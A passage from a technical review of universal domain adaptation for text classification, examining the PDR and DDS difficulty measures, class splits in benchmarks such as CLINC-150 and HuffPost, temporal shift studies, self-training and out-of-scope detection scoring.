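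The difference probably matters. Larson and colleagues tested BERT, a pretrained encoder from 2018, with a threshold on its class probabilities. It was 96.2% accurate on the 150 known intents but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope requests. Good out-of-scope requests are hard to collect. Only about 69% of the requests that crowd workers wrote for out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope, and checking them required expert knowledge of all 150 intents.

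### Classes divided by the alphabet

To decide which classes are private, Kim and colleagues followed earlier work on images. They sorted the class names alphabetically and made the first group common, the next source-private and the rest target-private. For the ten topic names that Larson and colleagues list, the rule gives this split:

| Group | Topics in CLINC-150 |
|---|---|
| Common | Auto & Commute, Banking, Credit Cards, Home |
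| Source-private | Kitchen & Dining, Meta, Small Talk |
| Target-private | Travel, Utility, Work |

Anyone can reproduce this split, and the researchers could not have picked it to favour a method. But the rule doesn't depend on what the classes mean. Banking and Credit Cards are on the same side. If one were common and the other target-private, unknown inputs would probably be harder to detect. Travel and Auto & Commute are on different sides, so a question about the distance from San Diego to Las Vegas is transferable, while a question about what to see in a town is unknown.

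Ten topics can be divided into groups of four, three and three in 4,200 ways, and alphabetical order gives only one of them. Kim and colleagues also ran their methods on three random splits each of CLINC-150 and MASSIVE but did not report the difficulty measures for those splits, so it is unclear how much of a setting's difficulty comes from the dataset and how much from the split.

The benchmark uses 11 of the 42 *HuffPost* categories, but the paper does not name them. This omission matters because near-duplicate categories could distort the results. If "Arts" were a common category and "Culture & Arts" a target-private one, a classifier that labeled a "Culture & Arts" headline as "Arts" would be marked wrong, even though most editors would accept that label.

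In all eight of Kim and colleagues' settings, the source and target each have private classes, so the benchmark contains no closed-set, partial or open-set case. Commonness ranges from 0.27 to 0.44. A text method could do well in all eight settings and still flag far too many texts as unknown when the target has no new classes. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025), a study of images, specifies separate class splits for these three cases and for the case with private classes on both sides.

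### Performance Drop Rate

You and colleagues had named the domain gap and the category gap, but Kim and colleagues found the existing definitions vague and proposed a number for each. The Performance Drop Rate (PDR) estimates the domain gap. They trained BERT on the labelled source texts and measured its accuracy on source texts that they had set aside for testing. Then they measured the accuracy of the same model, without adaptation, on the target:

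PDR = 100 × (accₛ − accₜ) / accₛ

Suppose the news site's classifier is 80% accurate on headlines from 2018 and 68% accurate on headlines from 2020 in the common sections. It has lost 12 points out of 80, so the PDR is 15. On a harder task, a fall from 50% to 38% would also be a loss of 12 points, but the PDR would be 24. Dividing by the source accuracy makes it easier to compare datasets where the model does well with datasets where it does badly.

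The formula does not specify which texts to include. The source has private classes that are absent from the target's transferable inputs, so the two accuracies may cover different sets of classes. Kim and colleagues do not state whether they left the source-private classes out of accₛ. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of three common classes and 70% accurate on each of four source-private ones, and that all seven are equally large. Its overall source accuracy is about 78.6%. If it is 80% accurate on the target, the PDR is −1.8 with all source classes included and 11.1 with only the common ones. A reader would take the first figure as a slight improvement, even though the classifier has become less accurate on the common classes.

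A change in the mix of classes can have a similar effect. If a classifier is 90% accurate on politics and 60% accurate on wellness, its overall accuracy is 75% when each section supplies half the headlines. If politics grows to 80% of headlines, accuracy rises to 84% and the PDR is −12, even though the headlines within each section are the same. If wellness grows to 80% instead, the PDR is 12. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher would have to keep the mix constant or average the accuracies of the classes.

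### Distinction Difficulty Score

The Distinction Difficulty Score (DDS) estimates the category gap. It uses the same source-trained BERT and takes a few more steps:

1. Run the source texts through the model and keep one vector for each, the one that BERT computes for a marker at the start of the text.
2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to these vectors. This is a bell curve in many dimensions, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the vectors scatter in each direction.
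3. Run the target texts through the model and compute the distance of each vector v from the source distribution.
4. Compute the AUROC of that distance for telling unknown inputs from transferable ones.
5. Subtract the AUROC from 1 and multiply by 100.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's vector lies from the mean of the source vectors, relative to their scatter in that direction. If the source vectors have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a text 4 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second.

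In a small example, four transferable headlines have distances from the source of 1.0, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0, and two unknown ones have distances of 1.8 and 2.6. They form eight pairs of one transferable and one unknown headline. The unknown headline is farther away in five of them, so the AUROC is 62.5% and the DDS is 37.5.

A detector that guesses has a DDS of 50, so a score in the thirties is poor. Amazon has the highest score in the benchmark, 36.04. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, meaning that in 36% of pairs the detector rates the transferable review as stranger than the unknown one. CLINC-150 has the lowest score, 13.45, with an AUROC of about 0.87.

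The score also depends on the domain gap, because its transferable inputs come from the target. In the example, suppose a change in wording adds 1 to the distance of every transferable headline and leaves the distances of the unknown headlines unchanged. Then the unknown headline is farther away in only two of the eight pairs, and the DDS doubles to 75 even though the new class is the same. A builder could separate the effect of the domain gap from that of the new class by computing a second AUROC that compares the unknown inputs with source texts from the common classes.

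Using one distribution for the whole source is another problem, because a classifier's vectors usually form a cluster for each class. Suppose politics headlines lie around −10 on a line and sport headlines around +10, each with a little scatter, and COVID-19 headlines lie around 0. The mean of the source is 0, so COVID-19 headlines look like the most typical texts, and the DDS is close to 100. Measuring from the nearest class instead makes them by far the least typical and brings the DDS close to 0.

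Kim and colleagues describe the DDS in terms of the Mahalanobis distance from a single source distribution, but when they used this distance as a detector in their experiments, they measured it from the nearest class. The detector performed worse than the two other scores they tried. On CLINC-150, with a threshold, it flagged 73% of the unknown inputs, but accuracy on the common classes was 17%, compared with 75% for the same kind of model using a cosine similarity score. A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 should not have to reject most transferable inputs to catch 73% of unknown ones. The two versions of the distance therefore probably behave differently, or vary a lot between training runs, and either would justify reporting the DDS with more than one scoring function.

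### What the eight settings cover

| Setting | PDR | DDS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HuffPost* 2013 | 7.87 | 19.67 | 80.3% |
| *HuffPost* 2014 | 20.69 | 27.79 | 72.2% |
| *HuffPost* 2015 | 20.47 | 25.71 | 74.3% |
| *HuffPost* 2016 | 25.00 | 31.19 | 68.8% |
| *HuffPost* 2017 | 33.62 | 31.74 | 68.3% |
| CLINC-150 | 11.59 | 13.45 | 86.6% |
| MASSIVE | 36.14 | 23.92 | 76.1% |
| Amazon | 15.45 | 36.04 | 64.0% |

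Kim and colleagues plotted these pairs and sorted the settings into four groups. CLINC-150 and *HuffPost* 2013 are easy on both measures, and *HuffPost* 2014 to 2016 are moderate. Amazon has a large category gap, and MASSIVE and *HuffPost* 2017 have a large domain gap. The boundaries between groups are a matter of judgement. *HuffPost* 2016 and 2017, for instance, are in different groups although their DDS values differ by only 0.55.

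Amazon and MASSIVE show most clearly why difficulty needs more than one measure. In Amazon, the classifier loses little accuracy when sentiment changes, as expected if most product words appear in both praise and complaints, but new product categories are hard to detect. In MASSIVE, the classifier loses over a third of its accuracy on the common topics, but it separates new topics from old ones better than in any *HuffPost* year except 2013.

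However, the benchmark has few such contrasts. Across the five *HuffPost* years, PDR and DDS rise almost together, with a correlation of about 0.95. Across all eight settings, the correlation is about 0.41, and most of the difference is due to Amazon and MASSIVE. If one method does better on Amazon and another on *HuffPost*, the cause could be the category gap, but it could also be the length of the texts, the 31 classes, or the label "other". A single dataset with a large category gap and a modest domain gap is not enough to separate these explanations.

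The five *HuffPost* settings also share their source headlines, their sections and presumably much of their source accuracy, so they are closer to five tests of one classifier than to tests on five datasets. A method could do best in five of the eight settings just because it suits short headlines.

### How far to trust the two measures

A developer with a new stream of unlabelled text cannot compute either measure, because PDR requires the correct labels of transferable target inputs and DDS requires knowing which inputs are unknown. Labelling a small sample helps only somewhat. If the news site's editors label 200 headlines from common sections in 2020 and the classifier gets 68% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. With a source accuracy of 80%, the PDR could be between about 7 and 23, which spans the easiest setting in the benchmark to a moderate one.

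Even within the benchmark, the values are not precise to two decimal places. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiments four times and reported the spread, but gave each PDR and DDS as a single number. The 0.22 difference between the PDRs of *HuffPost* 2014 and 2015 may therefore not be meaningful.

More seriously, both measures depend on BERT, as do all the methods that Kim and colleagues compared. If BERT's vectors do not separate two product categories, DDS will be high and every detector that uses those vectors will perform poorly. Finding that methods score lower in "difficult" settings is therefore partly circular, since the same vectors determine both the difficulty and the score. A stronger encoder might also change how the settings rank in difficulty. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, a larger model helped considerably on one pair of datasets but hardly at all on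 new *HuffPost* sections.

These objections apply mainly when PDR and DDS are treated as general properties of a dataset. They are much weaker when a designer uses the measures only to check a benchmark before adopting it. The designer already has the target labels, and both measures take little compute because they need only one trained model and no adaptation. They can show that a planned setting is too easy to distinguish good methods from bad ones, or that the unknown inputs are almost impossible to detect. Using the same encoder as the later experiments is an advantage here, because the designer wants to know what is difficult for the models under test.

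Kim and colleagues also used the measures to show that their settings do not all pose the same problem. PDR ranges from about 8 to 36 and DDS from about 13 to 36. These figures give readers evidence that moving from positive to negative reviews is a different kind of challenge from moving forward five years.

### Benchmarks without unknown classes

Two well-known benchmarks change the domain but keep the classes fixed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) combines ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. One of these datasets also uses Amazon reviews, but the model predicts the star rating, and the training and test reviews come from different people. This setup is closer to what a company faces than one where the classifier is trained only on praise. However, new reviewers still give between one and five stars, so the correct answer is always one of the classes the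 model was trained on.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, which covers five language tasks with 20 datasets. For each task, a model is trained on one dataset and tested on three others. In sentiment analysis, for example, it is trained on Amazon reviews and tested on texts such as tweets and film reviews. The researchers chose test sets that differed from the training texts and lowered a trained model's accuracy, which is similar in spirit to selecting settings by PDR. They could not have calculated a DDS, because BOSS has no unknown inputs.

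Both benchmarks are better than Kim and colleagues' for studying changes of domain. The texts in BOSS come from different sources and differ in many ways at once, and its tasks include classification, finding names and answering questions. But neither benchmark tests whether a model that has adapted well also accepts inputs it should reject, so a model would lose no points for giving a star rating to a shopping list.

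Adding unknown classes to datasets labelled with star ratings is not straightforward, because the ratings form a scale. If a builder withheld the four-star reviews, they would be a strange kind of unknown input, since they fall between the three-star and five-star reviews that remain. News sections, product types and request topics are easier to withhold. This helps explain why Kim and colleagues labelled their Amazon reviews by product category, although the original task was to predict stars.

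### What a builder has to decide and record

A universal-adaptation benchmark is the result of many small decisions, and some of them can change which method comes out ahead. At a minimum, a builder should settle and publish the following:

1. The level at which a class counts as new. For an assistant, this means saying whether an unsupported request within a known topic is transferable or unknown. For news, it means publishing any mapping between old and new section names.

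2. The names of the classes in each group, the rule that produced the groups, and the random seeds if there are any. At least one split should deliberately separate related classes, such as banking and credit cards, because an assistant's new functions will often resemble its old ones.

3. The range of overlaps. A target without unknown inputs shows how often a method raises false alarms, and a target without some of the source classes shows whether it keeps predicting them anyway.

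4. Which target texts a method may use for adaptation, and what share of them are unknown. These should not overlap with the test texts, and near-copies should stay on one side. Larson and colleagues put all the requests from one crowd worker into the same part of their dataset, since similar requests from the same person would otherwise make training and test data unrealistically alike. News agencies' stories need the same care, because slightly different versions of a headline may appear on several dates.

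5. How to choose the training settings. Kim and colleagues picked the learning rate and the moment to stop training by accuracy on source data, which is all that a developer without target labels can do. Keung and colleagues recommend the opposite for transfer between languages, namely choosing the model by its results on labelled target data, because choosing on the source can make results vary considerably. Their approach gives steadier comparisons, but it assumes labels that users of universal adaptation do not have.

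6. The exact definition of each difficulty measure: which classes enter the accuracies, whether the distances refer to the whole source or to its classes, and how much the values vary between runs. Computing them with a second encoder would show whether the order of the settings depends on the first. The builder should also record when each encoder's pretraining text ends, since a model trained on headlines from 2012 may have read about 2017 during pretraining.

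7. How to combine the results. If each *HuffPost* year counts as a separate setting, one archive supplies five-eighths of the average. Averaging the five years first reduces its weight to a quarter.

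## How text changes over time

In the five *HuffPost* settings of Kim and colleagues, the domains differ by date. Researchers call this temporal shift. Almost every classifier in use faces some of it, because its training text is older than the text it classifies.

### Splitting a dataset by date

Many tests of classifiers miss temporal shift because researchers shuffle the data and set aside a random part for testing. If the news site's developers did this with headlines from 2018 to 2020, headlines about empty stadiums would appear in both the training and test sets. The measured accuracy would be a fair estimate for other headlines from those three years, but probably too high for 2021. A time-ordered split avoids this by training on everything before a certain date and testing on everything after it.

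A lower score on a time-ordered split doesn't prove that the model is out of date, since the later headlines may be harder. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, kept the difficulty equal by testing two models on the same tweets. One model was trained only on older tweets, and the other on the same number of tweets, some of them from the test period. To avoid testing a model on its own training examples, they split the test set into four parts and scored each part with a model whose training data could include tweets from the other three.

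### The matrix of training and test periods

A single split by date gives a result for only one cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti divide the timeline into periods and fill in what they call a temporal drift matrix, M. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the score of a model trained on data up to the end of period i and tested on period j. They hold out 30% of each period from training so they can also test a model on periods it was trained on.

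Here is an invented matrix for the news site, with accuracies in percent on the common sections:

| Trained on headlines through | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 76 | 68 |
| 2019 | 81 | 82 | 75 |
| 2020 | 81 | 83 | 78 |

The diagonal cells (80, 82 and 78) come from models tested on the last period they were trained on. The cells to the right of the diagonal (76, 68 and 75) are the future cells, where the test headlines are newer than anything in the training set. Holzinger and Colletti summarise the matrix with the two averages and their difference:

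in-distribution score = mean of Mᵢᵢ

future score = mean of Mᵢⱼ over all cells with j > i

decay = in-distribution score − future score

The in-distribution score is 80 and the future score is 73, so the decay is 7 points. For an error measure, where lower is better, decay is the future score minus the in-distribution score, so a positive decay always means worse performance. The remaining cells, to the left of the diagonal, show whether a retrained model still handles old headlines.

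Decay reflects both the age of the model and the difficulty of the test period. In the first row, accuracy falls by 12 points between 2018 and 2020. In the last column, the model trained through 2020 gets 78% of the 2020 headlines right, which is 10 points more than the model in the first row. The other two points of the fall occur because 2020 is a harder year than 2018. Differences in difficulty can even change the sign of the result. Holzinger and Colletti also tested image models on a century of American school portraits, and convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1978 were 5.3 points more accurate on later years than on 1978, presumably because the later portraits were easier.

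When training sets are cumulative, comparing down a column has its own problem, because later models have also seen more data. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2025) avoided this by training on one period at a time and cutting every period to the size of the smallest. On customer reviews from Trustpilot in four languages, the English, French and Danish classifiers lost more than 3% when trained on the first period and tested on the last. Differences between neighbouring periods were usually smaller.

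### Reading the *HuffPost* series

Kim and colleagues' PDR values for *HuffPost* (the percentage of BERT's 2012 accuracy lost on the common sections) are one row of such a matrix. They are 7.87 for 2013, 20.69 for 2014, 20.47 for 2015, 25.00 for 2016 and 33.62 for 2017. The loss jumps by almost 13 points between 2013 and 2014, then stays flat for a year before rising again. If the passing of time alone made headlines harder, the loss would probably grow more smoothly. A change in what *HuffPost* covered, or in how its editors assigned sections, could have produced the jump.

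Kim and colleagues trained only on 2012 headlines, so their model may have done badly on 2014 headlines either because it was out of date or because that year's headlines are harder. Testing a model trained on 2014 headlines would help to separate these explanations, since it would do well on 2014 if the first is right and badly if the second is.

BERT came out in 2018, after all of these headlines had appeared, so the names and events in the 2017 headlines may already have been in its pretraining text. A company that trains a classifier today and uses it for five years doesn't have this advantage. The series may therefore understate the effect of using old labels with an old encoder.

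### Findings from 2021 to 2024

Earlier researchers had already studied whether this advantage is large. In 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models do worse on text written after their training data ends. In 2022, Luu and colleagues measured similar losses in performance over shorter periods on tasks such as classification. They concluded that adding text from the test period to the pretraining data does not reliably remove the loss. The *Wild-Time* benchmark, also from 2022, included a task of sorting papers on the preprint site arXiv into 172 subject categories by title. Holzinger and Colletti put the loss on this task at roughly 20% and add that methods for continual learning or for generalising across domains did little to reduce it.

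Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested ten pretrained language models on five tasks with tweets. The model trained only on older tweets scored lower by the following averages:

| Task | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding names and their types | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | 1.7 |
| Classifying topics | 0.8 |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.1 |

They attribute the pattern to names and events. To find a name in a tweet or work out its meaning, a model needs to know who or what the tweet mentions, and the hate speech tweets came from searches for particular events. The sentiment of a tweet, however, is usually clear from its other words. News sections probably fall in between, because a headline with an unfamiliar footballer's name may still contain the word "goal".

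The hate speech figure needs some caution because its test tweets all come from ten days in March 2015, so they may reflect a few events more than a period of time. The share of hateful tweets also differs between the two training sets. When the researchers made the shares equal, the average advantage of recent training examples fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, so label shift accounts for part of the loss.

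Their results on pretraining agree with those of Luu and colleagues. Some of the language models had been pretrained on tweets from the test period and others hadn't. On finding names, recent labelled examples improved the two groups' scores by 3.5% and 3.8%. On topics, the improvement was 2.0% for the models pretrained on such tweets and only 0.6% for the others, the opposite of what one would expect if pretraining had made up for the lack of recent labelled examples. Pretraining on text about 2017 may therefore have helped BERT less than the dates of its pretraining data suggest.

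### Do the best models age fastest?

In a July 2026 study, Holzinger and Colletti examined whether some kinds of network age faster than others. For text, they compared four families of small networks, all given the same vectors from a frozen copy of RoBERTa. Feed-forward networks average the vectors and ignore word order. Convolutional networks process short runs of words, recurrent networks process a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and transformers relate every token to every other. They also tested several pretrained encoders with only a simple final layer on top.

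Their arXiv task covers papers from 2000 to 2025 in seven subjects, three from computer science and four from physics. The score is the AUROC averaged over the seven subjects. All four families began between 97.2% and 98.1%, and each lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points on future years. The simple final layers lost about as much, except those on the encoders DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, which lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

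These losses are larger than they look. One of the transformers fell from 97.9% to 95.1%, so the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2% to 5%. This is still hard to compare with the 20% loss in *Wild-Time*, where a model has to pick one of 172 categories without seeing an abstract.

Some of the loss may also not be due to ageing. That transformer, trained on papers up to 2016, scored 98.7% on papers from 2016 and averaged 96.5% on later ones. A version trained on papers up to 2024 also scored 96.5% on papers from 2024. Recent papers seem harder to sort even for an up-to-date model, perhaps because the three computer science subjects (machine learning, computer vision and artificial intelligence) overlap so much.

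Holzinger and Colletti suggest that arXiv losses are small because RoBERTa had learned the relevant vocabulary before any of the small networks received the papers. But according to Ushio and Camacho-Collados, RoBERTa's pretraining text ends in February 2019, so this explanation cannot account for vocabulary that appeared in the following six years. A simpler explanation is that physics and machine-learning papers are easy to tell apart in any year.

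The other text task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, split into half-year periods. The score is a squared error that weights the five ratings equally. Here the model families did differ. The best recurrent network had an error of 0.680 on reviews from the period it was trained on, compared with about 0.761 for the feed-forward networks. On later reviews, the error grew by up to 0.128 for recurrent networks and up to 0.089 for feed-forward networks. The researchers conclude that the models that fit a period most closely rely on details of how people wrote at the time, which are the first to stop being useful.

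However, faster decay doesn't mean a worse result. The table gives the average error on all reviews after the cutoff, by family:

| Family | Trained to early 2014 | Early 2017 | Early 2020 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.993 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.789 |
| Recurrent | 1.101 | 0.794 | 0.723 | 0.710 |
| Transformer | 0.967 | 0.784 | 0.748 | 0.721 |
| Pretrained encoder with simple final layer | 1.351 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.921 |

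Recurrent networks do worse than feed-forward ones only in the first column. The models in that column had the longest future period to predict, but they had also learned from just one half-year of reviews, so too little data may explain their errors as well as age does. At the three later cutoffs, the recurrent networks decay faster but are still more accurate. DeBERTa-v3 has the smallest decay, 0.043, but its future error of 0.849 is higher than that of every other transformer and every recurrent network. The future score is a better guide for choosing a model than decay, which would often lead a developer to pick a steady but poor one.

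### Training a language model on each year separately

All of these experiments vary the dates of the labelled examples. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum instead varied the dates of the pretraining text. They trained a new language model from scratch for each year of each of three large collections of web pages that begin in 2013. Every model had 411 million parameters and learned from about 8.2 billion tokens.

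They then measured L(s, t), the loss of a model trained on year s when it predicts text from year t. A higher loss means worse predictions. Since some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

If a model trained on pages from 2014 has a loss of 3.10 on pages from 2020, and a model trained on pages from 2020 has a loss of 3.00 on them, the older model's excess loss is 0.10. This compares models down a column, and because all the models learned from the same amount of text, the difference isn't due to the amount of training text.

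In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger when a model was trained on older text and tested on newer text, such as 2014 and 2020, than the other way around. This makes sense, since people keep writing about past events but can't write about future ones, such as the 2020 lockdowns. A researcher who tests a model on text older than its training data will therefore tend to underestimate its excess loss on newer text.

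Part of this change comes from how people collected the pages. The sharpest break came in 2017, when Common Crawl, whose archive supplies all three collections, began to cover many more sites. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text written by language models probably contributed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but most of the trends began well before.

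Thomas and colleagues also compared pretraining on all years up to a cutoff with pretraining on only the last five. The five-year models were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but neither option was clearly better for arXiv papers. This is compatible with the finding that more recent pretraining text doesn't help models classify tweets, because a model can get better at predicting words without getting better at classifying texts.

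### Using old scores to predict new ones

Anyone who uses a finished model needs to know how well it will do on next year's text. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They also ran the six Qwen3 models in a mode that writes out its reasoning first, for a total of 19 models. The models received instructions but no further training. The 12 datasets include patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and the arXiv task from *Wild-Time*. For each model and dataset, Thomas and colleagues predicted the next score from the earlier ones. The table shows the average prediction error in points.

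| Prediction for the next period | Error, yearly scores | Error, monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Most benchmarks average scores over all dates, which gives the worst predictions. Using the latest yearly score instead cuts the error by about a third, and a sophisticated forecaster improves on that by almost nothing. Monthly scores fluctuate more, so using several of them works better. The gain is only about one point a year, which matters mainly when two models have similar scores. It was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, where using the latest monthly score cut the error from 15.5 points to 8.5.

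Old scores can also make the wrong model look best. On the arXiv task, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over past years for all 11 predicted years, but Qwen3-32B with written reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Using the latest monthly score reduced the prediction error but picked the best model less often than the overall average did. Much of the improvement was the same for all 19 models, so that part had no effect on their order.

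Scores don't always fall with time. Thomas and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna without web access. On questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both models scored higher for later articles. They also had to identify which works a passage cites, using papers from 2012 to 2025, and scored lower for later papers. Neither trend proves that the models are ageing. The training data may contain more about recent news, and the citation task gets harder if later papers have longer reference lists, because the model chooses among all the works a paper cites. Like the *HuffPost* series, each of these series is a single row of a matrix.

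In a controlled experiment from the same study, Thomas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to classify software flaws by their underlying cause, using labelled examples either from all earlier years or only from the latest one. With equal numbers of examples, training on the latest year improved accuracy on the following year by an average of 2.63 points. However, this approach requires labels for the recent examples, which are not available in universal adaptation.

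### Learning from the model's own labels

One way to do without new labels is self-training, in which a model labels new text itself and then learns from its own answers. Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*, did this one period at a time:

1. Put the labelled source texts in a store.
2. Train a model on the store, repeating examples from the rarer classes until all classes are equally large.
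3. Use the model to label the texts of the next period.
4. Add these texts and their predicted labels to the store, and go back to step 2.

The method assumes that text changes little from one period to the next, so most of the predicted labels are right and the model can follow a large change in small steps. The researchers compared this with a fixed-size store that drops its oldest examples, and with a one-step version in which the original model labels every later period at once. They also tried further pretraining on the target text and alignment, which here meant training the encoder to fool a domain discriminator.

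They used four datasets of dated texts. The tasks were to detect tweets opposing COVID-19 vaccination, identify the stance of tweets on company mergers, classify terms in computer science abstracts by type, and identify who had published a document. The table gives BERT-large's macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each class and average the results over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

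| Method | Vaccination | Mergers | Scientific terms | Publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.9 | 61.8 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Alignment | 51.9 | 64.7 | 51.1 | 44.0 |
| Further pretraining | 52.4 | 66.4 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Self-training in one step | 46.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 36.3 |
| Self-training, fixed store | 56.9 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| Self-training, growing store | 61.1 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 49.2 |
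| Full supervision | 68.7 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 65.1 |

Self-training with a growing store was best on all four and closed between 35% and 72% of the gap to full supervision. Alignment closed at most 17%. The growing store probably beats the fixed one because it never drops the source examples, the only ones labeled by people. However, it makes each round of training take longer than the last.

The one-step version did worse than no adaptation on two of the four datasets. Liu and colleagues similarly found that one round of self-labelling lowered the score on their reviews in English, German and Danish and raised it only in French. If the original model is wrong about many of the new texts, training on its answers teaches the next model the same mistakes.

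A larger model helped more than any of these methods. FLAN-T5-XXL, a language model from 2022, scored 79.5 on the vaccination tweets without adaptation, well above BERT-large with full supervision. Incremental self-training still raised its score to 82.1, though there was much less room for improvement.

### A mixture of experts for different kinds of text

Liu and colleagues proposed Mixture of Temporal Experts, a method that does not retrain on the new texts. It first turns the source texts into vectors and sorts them into as many clusters as there are time periods, with one small network, or expert, for each cluster. A router sends each incoming text to the experts that suit it best. Each expert also receives the difference between the text's vector and the centre of the expert's cluster, which indicates how far the text has moved from the source texts in that cluster. The prediction is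 a weighted average of the experts' outputs.

On the reviews, this raised the unadapted model's macro F1 from 48.9 to 53.3 in English, from 35.1 to 45.0 in French, from 34.0 to 46.7 in German and from 49.8 to 52.8 in Danish. On European Union laws in 23 languages, with training texts up to 2010 and test texts from 2012 to 2016, it beat a method that trains on the periods in chronological order. The gain ranged from 6.8 points in Portuguese to 20.8 in Finnish.

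This improvement may have little to do with time. The method clusters texts by content, not date, so an expert may specialise in a kind of review instead of a period. German gained the most, although it was not one of the three languages with reported losses above 3%. The researchers note that German had the most unequal classes, with 43 reviews in the largest for every one in the smallest, and that the method helps with rare classes. On the EU laws, AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose by at most 2.1 points and fell slightly in Portuguese. Testing the method on held-out texts from the training period would show whether it corrects for ageing or simply classifies better in any year.

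### Adapting at the moment of use

Test-time adaptation updates a model with the unlabelled texts people submit to it. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) applied it to detectors of AI-written text. These detectors need examples of human writing to train on, and the examples get older every year because it has been hard since 2022 to be sure that new text is human.

To measure the effect on text known to be human or AI-written, Ren and colleagues pretended that language models had spread in 2010. They trained an ordinary detector on sentences from that year's arXiv abstracts and on AI rewrites of them, then tested it on sentences from each year up to 2020. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written put the share at 2.3% for abstracts from 2010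 and 15.1% for those from 2020, when the true figure must have been close to zero.

The adaptive detector starts from a set of texts known to be AI-written and an unlabelled mixture from the current year. It estimates what share of the mixture is AI-written, removes that share by taking out the highest-scoring texts, and trains on the rest as if humans had written them. It then repeats these steps. The share of human sentences it recognized hardly changed, from 90.2% in 2010 to 89.8% in 2020.

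However, besides unlabelled text, the adaptive detector had newer AI-written examples. These were rewrites of abstracts from the year of the test, so they reflected new research topics, while the ordinary detector had only rewrites from 2010. The researchers also report that the adaptive detector was worse at detecting AI text, and they doubt that it would stay reliable over many years. Still, the method is relevant to universal adaptation because it separates one labelled class from everything else in an unlabelled mixture. PULSE, by Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, addresses the same problem with several known classes.

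### New classes in dated tests

Most of these tests measure only half of what universal adaptation requires:

| Test | New classes in the test period |
|---|---|
| *HuffPost* settings of Kim and colleagues | Yes, four sections that the source lacks |
| *Wild-Time*, arXiv papers | No, the same 172 categories throughout |
| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | No, new names but the same labels |
| Holzinger and Colletti, text tasks | No, seven subjects or five star ratings |
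| Thomas and colleagues | None that a model has to flag |
| Chuang and colleagues | No, the same labels in every period |
| Liu and colleagues | No, star ratings or 21 legal subjects |
| Ren and colleagues, test from 2010 to 2020 | No, human or AI-written |

Even in the first row, the new sections are new only because of their place in the alphabet. The other researchers had good reasons to keep the classes fixed, since scores are hard to compare across years if the list of answers changes. But real lists do change. ArXiv has renamed some of its categories, and Thomas and colleagues had to restore three old names to match the labels in *Wild-Time*. They also used current classification codes for patents granted as early as 2006, which hides when a new technology got its own code.

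New classes would be a particular problem for self-training. Suppose the news site's 2018 classifier labels the headlines of 2020, files those about COVID-19 under politics and travel, and adds them to the store. The next model learns to associate "infections" with travel and becomes more confident about the mistake. A growing store would keep these labels permanently. The developers could leave out headlines with a low maximum probability, but they would also lose many sport headlines in new wording, which the model needs in order to adapt. Chuang and colleagues' results don't show how serious this would be, because every text in their experiments belonged to one of the old classes.

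## How a model's answers are scored

Leaving out headlines with a low maximum probability is one use of a general rule for turning a score into a decision:

answer(x) = the most probable source class if s(x) > w, otherwise "unknown"

Here s is the scoring function, which rates how familiar each text looks, and w is the threshold. Kim and colleagues add this rule to closed-set adaptation methods, which would otherwise give every text a source label. They apply the rule after adapting the model because they expect a detector applied before adaptation to flag the whole target domain.

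### Three scoring functions

Kim and colleagues tried three scoring functions. The first is the maximum softmax probability, where pₖ is the probability of class k:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Using the largest softmax probability as the score assumes that a text from a new class leaves the classifier undecided among the old ones. The score can mislead when the classifier is overconfident or when a text fits two old classes. Another weakness is that softmax uses only the differences between class scores. Class scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and class scores of −8, −9, −10 and −10 both give a largest probability of 61%. If low scores in every class mean that a headline fits no section, softmax discards that information.

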